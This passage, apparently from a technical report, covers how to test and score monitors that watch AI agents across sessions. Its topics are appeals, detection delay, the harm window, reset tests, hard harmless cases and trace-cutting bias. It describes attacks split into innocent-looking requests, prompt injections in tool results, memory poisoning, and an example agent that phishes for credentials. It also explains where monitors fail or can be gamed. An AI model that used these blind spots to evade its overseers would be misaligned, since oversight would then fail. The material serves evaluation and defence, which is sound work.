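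Shared infrastructure can be misleading too. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an AI company had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. The customers believed they were using that company's own model. Banning those accounts would be justified, but it would also affect customers who didn't know the accounts existed.

### What appeals and human review can repair

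Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for bans of all kinds, not only those based on grouping:

| January–June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 |

Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year. The overturned bans amount to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is the error rate, because many people with fraudulent accounts will never appeal, and some people banned by mistake probably don't either.

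According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Someone who unknowingly used the model through a reseller has no account to log in with.

A person grouped with strangers also has trouble appealing, because the evidence is largely other people's conversations, which the provider can't properly show them. They can explain their own requests, but not why those requests resemble somebody else's. A successful appeal can restore the account, but it can't make up for work the person couldn't do in the meantime.

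Human review before a ban, which Khilar also recommends, would prevent more of this harm. For example, a reviewer could check whether a group of accounts belongs to one company and ask the company to confirm it. But reviewing the 400 false flags at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours.

A reviewer can't approve every refusal in real time, so the monitor could refuse or delay a single request based on evidence from the whole cluster of accounts. The provider should ban an account only if a person finds evidence in that account's own sessions.

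When an appeal succeeds, the provider also has to correct the monitor's state. If the person's conversations remain in the cluster as suspicious entries, a similar request from them or anyone else may raise the same alarm. The reviewer should remove those entries, recalculate the cluster's evidence and recheck any other refusals that relied on them. Deleting the whole cluster would be quicker, but like any reset it could erase evidence of a real campaign.

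## Testing a monitor when there are no episodes to count

Researchers often score a monitor by the share of episodes it judges correctly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends episode-level figures for release decisions in high-risk fields, where harm usually belongs to one episode, such as a completed workflow or a stretch of driving. The office assistant produces a single months-long trace. If that trace counts as one episode and contains one violation, a monitor that raises one alarm at any time scores 100%, even if the alarm had nothing to do with the violation.

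*SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing detectors of epileptic seizures in continuous brain recordings, warns that scoring each sample and scoring each seizure can lead to very different conclusions. Agents' traces have the same problem. Suppose one campaign has 54 harmful events and three others have two each. A monitor that flags every event in the long campaign and nothing else finds 90% of the harmful events but only 25% of the campaigns. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) reduces this distortion in industrial data by counting each abnormal stretch once.

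### Six measures on a 30-day trace

Suppose the firm replays 30 days of recorded work through its monitor. The trace contains 3,000 events and four campaigns by outsiders to misuse the assistant. Alarms can't stop the assistant in a replay, so the testers can compare each alarm with what happened next.

| Campaign | Assistant first commits to something harmful | Harm is done | First alarm | Result |
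|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor obtains the customer list | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 6 | Caught in time |
| Invented supplier gets paid | Day 12 | Day 14 | Day 17 | Caught too late |
| Former employee has contracts deleted | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 19 | False alarm, then missed |
| Stranger collects staff salaries | Day 25 | Day 28 | None | Missed |

The monitor raised the alarm on day 19 when the former employee asked where the firm keeps its contracts, a question anyone might ask. It raised no further alarm when the assistant agreed to delete the contracts.

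The monitor also raised five alarms about ordinary work, and a mail outage left it with 60 "unknown" verdicts. Its state held 40 records on day 10, 55 on day 20 and 70 on day 30.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns caught | Share with an alarm after the first harmful commitment | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Caught before the harm | Share with an alarm between that commitment and the harm | 1 of 4 (25%) |
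| Detection delay | Time from the first harmful commitment to the alarm | 1 day and 5 days; average 3 |
| False alarms per agent-day | False alarms divided by days of work, added up over all agents | 6 in 30 days (0.2) |
| Memory growth | Records added per 1,000 events | 15 |
| "Unknown" verdicts | Share of all verdicts | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |

The average delay leaves out the two campaigns the monitor missed, so missing hard campaigns can improve the figure. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes an average with a maximum tolerable delay. If the firm sets the maximum at 10 days and counts each missed campaign as 10, the average rises from 3 days to 6.5.

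A rate of 0.2 false alarms per agent-day corresponds to an average run length of five days. Three of the six false alarms came within ten minutes and concerned the same email. If the testers count those three as one, the rate falls to 0.13. *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors* notes that joining false detections less than 30 seconds apart always gives a better figure, so a test report has to state its merging rule. The unit of the rate should also suit the people who respond to the alarms. The review *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges* suggests false alarms per patient-day for intensive care, but false candidates per recording for a routine 20-minute test.

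The 2% rate of "unknown" verdicts is misleadingly low because most events, such as opening a file, can't break any of the rules. If only 600 events were messages, payments or deletions and all 60 "unknown" verdicts fell on those, the rate among events that could break a rule is 10%.

The trend in memory use matters more than the final size. At 15 records per 1,000 events, the monitor would have about 570 records after a year, which is no problem. A 30-day trace is too short to show whether the list of payments levels off, because the first payments only start to leave R2's window as the trace ends.

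Four campaigns are also too few for a reliable percentage. If the monitor had the same chance of catching each campaign, catching two out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it falls within what they call the harm window. The window starts at the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action and ends at the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal.

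In one of their transcripts, which has 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 but doesn't commit to sending it until message 25. It then collects passwords from the replies, logs in to a company's staff portal and, at message 68, emails financial data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is too early, because an unsent draft does no harm, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

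The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests | 582 |
| Harmless tasks of several steps | 583 |
| The same split tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses | 1,644 |
| Runs with an attacker's instructions in a tool result | 2,828 |

The tasks come from existing collections, but a Gemma 4 model wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and tool results in the split tasks. It also completed the injection runs once the attacker's instructions arrived. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The next table shows four of them, with Gemma 4 as the judge and at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

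| What the judge does | Split tasks flagged | First flag in window | Injections flagged | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the conversation and rates its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Can't meet the 10% limit | |
| Reads the conversation and rates the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
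| Picks out suspicious quotations, then rates those | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The judge of overall intent has the highest detection rate on split tasks and the worst timing. Much of its timing gap arises because it often flags the user's request, one message before the agent agrees to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only flags on the agent's own messages, its share in the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%. One message makes little difference in a campaign that lasts weeks, so the firm would do better to measure timing in hours or days.

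The figures for split tasks are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same harmless conversations they used for scoring. When they chose thresholds on separate data, across 500 random divisions, the judge of quotations fell to 36% and the judge of the latest action to 26%. The judge that reads only one message scored 33%, moving it into second place among these four.

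The position of the window is partly a matter of judgement. A language model marked where the window begins in the split tasks, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of 40 transcripts. Testers should therefore have two people label each campaign, and should report how much the score changes if the window starts a little earlier. Allowing four extra messages raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

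Each transcript in the benchmark is judged as a single conversation, so the benchmark can't test whether a monitor remembers anything between sessions. To use the harm window on the office's trace, the testers would have to mark the window across sessions. The window for the customer list, for example, runs from day 5 to day 8 and contains three nightly restarts.

Testers would also have to decide which alarm belongs to which campaign. The benchmark counts only the first flag in a transcript, so in a trace that never ends, one early false alarm would keep the monitor from getting credit for any later alarm. If testers match alarms to campaigns by date alone, a monitor that raises an alarm every morning would get credit for catching all four campaigns in time. An alarm should count only if it cites events from the campaign, such as the note or file that contains the customer list.

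### Why the earliest alarm is not the best

If testers reward early alarms without checking what caused them, a monitor scores best by raising an alarm about everything immediately. In the 30-day trace, the false alarm on day 19 came one day before the former employee's campaign produced any evidence. Counting it as a delay of minus one day would improve the monitor's score by lowering the average delay from 3 days to 1.7.

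*StepShield* shows how large this effect can be in a test that compared a guardrail that searches for 847 suspicious patterns with a language-model judge. The table also shows how many alarms came at the first violating step or within the next three.

| | Pattern guardrail | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| Alarms in that period, as a share of detected runs | 23% | 89% |
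| Average time of alarm | 5 steps before the violation | 0.4 steps before |
| Harmless runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% |

An alarm at a random step would fall in the right period 24% of the time, so the guardrail's timing was no better than chance. Its detection rate doesn't reflect this, because a flag on harmless code early in a harmful run counts as a success.

Some early alarms are still useful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags raised before the harm window and found that 18 were for preparation, such as forging a document or searching for someone's login details. Two more were for steps that were already harmful, so the window had been labeled as starting too late. A person might reasonably want to review all of these, though blocking the agent at that stage would also stop some harmless work. Testers should report early alarms separately so that a firm can decide how useful they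 are.

### The reset test

The definition of a reset-safe rule compares a monitor that has kept its state with one that has lost it. The same comparison can test a real monitor, including the code that saves and restores its state:

1. Run the monitor on a recorded trace several times without interruption. If it uses a language-model judge, note how often its verdicts differ between identical runs.
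2. Choose a position between two events. Stop the monitor there, restart it the way the firm would in practice, and give it the rest of the trace.
3. Run an uninterrupted monitor on the same trace. If the restart adds an event to the trace, add that event here too.
4. Compare the verdicts on every later event. Record each difference as a missed violation, a false alarm or a definite verdict that has become "unknown".
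5. Repeat this at every position, including before the first event and after the last. Then repeat the whole test with a session boundary, a context compaction and a restart of the agent, leaving the monitor running each time.

Step 3 matters because the monitor for R4 can detect an overdue request when a restart event arrives. If only one run included that event, the testers might wrongly attribute the resulting difference between the runs to lost state.

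The monitor passes if it never misses a violation or raises a false alarm that the uninterrupted monitor wouldn't. An "unknown" verdict is acceptable while the monitor is recovering missing events, but it should disappear once those events arrive.

Restarting the monitor once at a random position in the trace would be a poor test. Suppose Dana opts out at event 500 and the assistant writes to her at event 520. A monitor that loses its list of opt-outs when it restarts gives a wrong verdict only if the restart happens at one of the 20 positions between these events. The trace has 3,001 positions, so one random restart would reveal the fault less than 1% of the time.

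If the assistant never writes to anyone who has opted out, no position will reveal the fault. The testers can solve this by adding probes, which are invented events that depend on the saved state:

- For R1, the assistant deletes an item whose approval is still in force.
- For R2, it makes a payment one dollar above what remains of the limit.
- For R3, it sends a message to someone who has opted out.
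- For R4, a timer event arrives 31 days after an erasure request that is still open.

Each probe needs its own copy of the trace, because an invented payment would change the total for later ones.

Testing every position in a 3,000-event trace means replaying about 4.5 million events. At the speed Demir and Ulus measured for their combined monitor, this would take a few seconds. If the monitor is deterministic, testers can stop each run as soon as its state matches that of the uninterrupted monitor, since all later verdicts must then agree. A language-model judge is too expensive to test this way, so testers could restart it only after events that change its state and at a random sample of other positions.

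The testers should also run the whole trace with a restart every night. Some faults appear only at the second restart, for example if the monitor restores its state correctly but then fails to save it again.

### Dropped events and other changes

The same method works for other disturbances. Testers change the trace in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdicts, then check whether the monitor's verdicts change the same way.

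| Change | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Dana's opt-out but keep the other events' sequence numbers | "Unknown" for a later message to her | Monitor treats a lost event as one that never happened |
| Give the assistant new session and agent identifiers halfway through | Same verdicts | State filed under the session or agent |
| Change Dana's address after she opts out and link it to her contact record | Messages to the new address break R3 | State filed under the address |
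| Insert 10,000 harmless events between the opt-out and the message | Same verdicts | Monitor evicts the opt-out, or a judge overlooks it |
| Lower R2's limit from $500 to $400 on day 15 | New limit applies to later payments; earlier verdicts stay the same | Monitor clears its payments when the rule changes |
| Introduce R3 on day 15 without access to older mail | "Unknown" for contacts who may have opted out earlier | Monitor starts with an empty list and treats it as complete |

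The inserted events have to fit between the original events without changing their times. If they made the trace last longer, payments could drop out of R2's window, which would change the correct verdicts. The testers can repeat this test with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 events to see when a judge starts to miss the violation, and measure memory use in the same runs.

Tests for dropped events should remove each event in turn, then remove whole blocks of events to simulate a crash. Any definite verdict on a shortened trace that differs from the verdict on the full trace is an error.

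### Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones

A false positive rate can vary widely depending on which harmless cases the testers choose. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory. The paper first measured false positives on sessions in which someone had planted an entry but the agent had leaked nothing. In a later test on 4,160 sessions of ordinary memory use with 13 models, the detector flagged 41.2% of the sessions. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to its team performs the same operations as one that leaks data. The two differ only in the recipient, which the detector ignored by design.

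The firm therefore needs a long, unselected stretch of ordinary work, which is the only suitable data for measuring false alarms per agent-day. It also needs harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. CSTM-Bench, for example, reports its ordinary and hard harmless cases separately.

One way to make hard cases is to copy a harmful case and change only the fact that makes it harmful:

- Dana opts back in before the assistant writes to her, in a version of R3 that allows this.
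- The user revokes an approval and then gives it again before the deletion.
- The assistant spends $400 twice, but 31 days apart.
- The assistant sends the customer list to the firm's own accountant, who is entitled to have it.

*StepShield* pairs each harmful run with one that completes the same task faithfully, so a monitor can't tell them apart by the task alone. If all the attacks in a test came from one computer, a monitor could also score well by recognising the computer. To prevent this, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests attacks alongside harmless sessions from the same machines. It also excludes 396 of its 4,047 sessions from the scores as ambiguous. That may be reasonable when nobody can say what the right verdict is, but a deployed monitor still has to give verdicts on such sessions, so testers should report those verdicts separately.

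### How cutting a trace changes the score

Testers often cut long recordings into shorter samples, which can make a monitor look better than it is. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues showed the same effect with medical records in *Temporal bias in case-control design* (2021). They trained programs to predict childbirth from one month of records taken three months before the birth. The programs did well on other records chosen the same way, but their performance collapsed when they had to predict the year's births from every patient's January records, because many of the women who gave birth late in the year weren't yet pregnant in January. The more complex program did better than the simpler one on the first test and worse on the second.

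The first test used information from the future, since a doctor can't know that a patient is three months from giving birth. A monitor's test also uses future information if every harmful sample ends just after the harmful act while harmless samples end at random points. The suspicious events are then always recent, which makes them easier for a judge to detect than if they were in the middle of a month's work.

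Cutting can also hide the benefit of memory, which the test is supposed to measure. If the testers cut the 30-day trace into days, no sample contains both Dana's opt-out on Monday and the message on Tuesday, so a monitor with memory gets the same score as one without it. Sample length can also affect the score. If harmful samples are longer than harmless ones, a monitor that adds up suspicion will score well partly because it has more time to reach the alarm level.

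Balancing the samples also inflates the share of alarms that are correct. Half the runs in *StepShield*'s main test were harmful. If a more realistic 8.1% were harmful, only about 60% of the language-model judge's alarms would be correct.

The safest approach is to replay whole recordings in order. *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection* does this with each patient's recordings, without shuffling, balancing or resampling them. If the firm has to use shorter pieces, it should choose their start and end times without looking at the violations, and start the monitor on each piece in the state it would have reached by that point. The data for setting thresholds should come from an earlier period than the test data or from different customers, so that parts of one campaign don't appear in both.

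### A checklist for reviewers

Azarafrooz spells out the only kind of claim that a CSTM-Bench score supports, which gives the share of attacks detected before the harmful act together with false positive rates for both kinds of harmless case. A reviewer can hold any claim that a monitor works across sessions to a similar standard by asking:

1. What does the monitor keep between sessions, under which state key, and what event ends each record?
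2. Do the tests include campaigns in which every session looks harmless by itself? How does the same monitor score if it is cleared after each session?
3. Did the monitor have to work out which sessions belong together, or did the testers group them in advance?
4. Did the testers restart the monitor at every position, and did they use probes where the recording contained no violation?
5. How many campaigns did the monitor catch, out of how many? How many alarms came before the evidence, inside the harm window and after the harm?
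6. How did the testers decide that an alarm belonged to a campaign, and how did they count missed campaigns in the average delay?
7. How many false alarms were there per agent-day of unselected work, and did the testers merge any? Zero in 30 agent-days is still compatible with a true rate of one every ten days.
8. How did the monitor do on harmless cases that differ from harmful ones in a single fact, and how many ambiguous cases did the testers leave out?
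9. Did they set the thresholds on separate data and replay the test traces whole and in order?
10. What share of verdicts was "unknown" among events that could break a rule, and did the agent go ahead in those cases?
11. How do memory, cost and detection change when the trace is ten times as long?
12. What happens when events go missing, identifiers change or the firm amends a rule?
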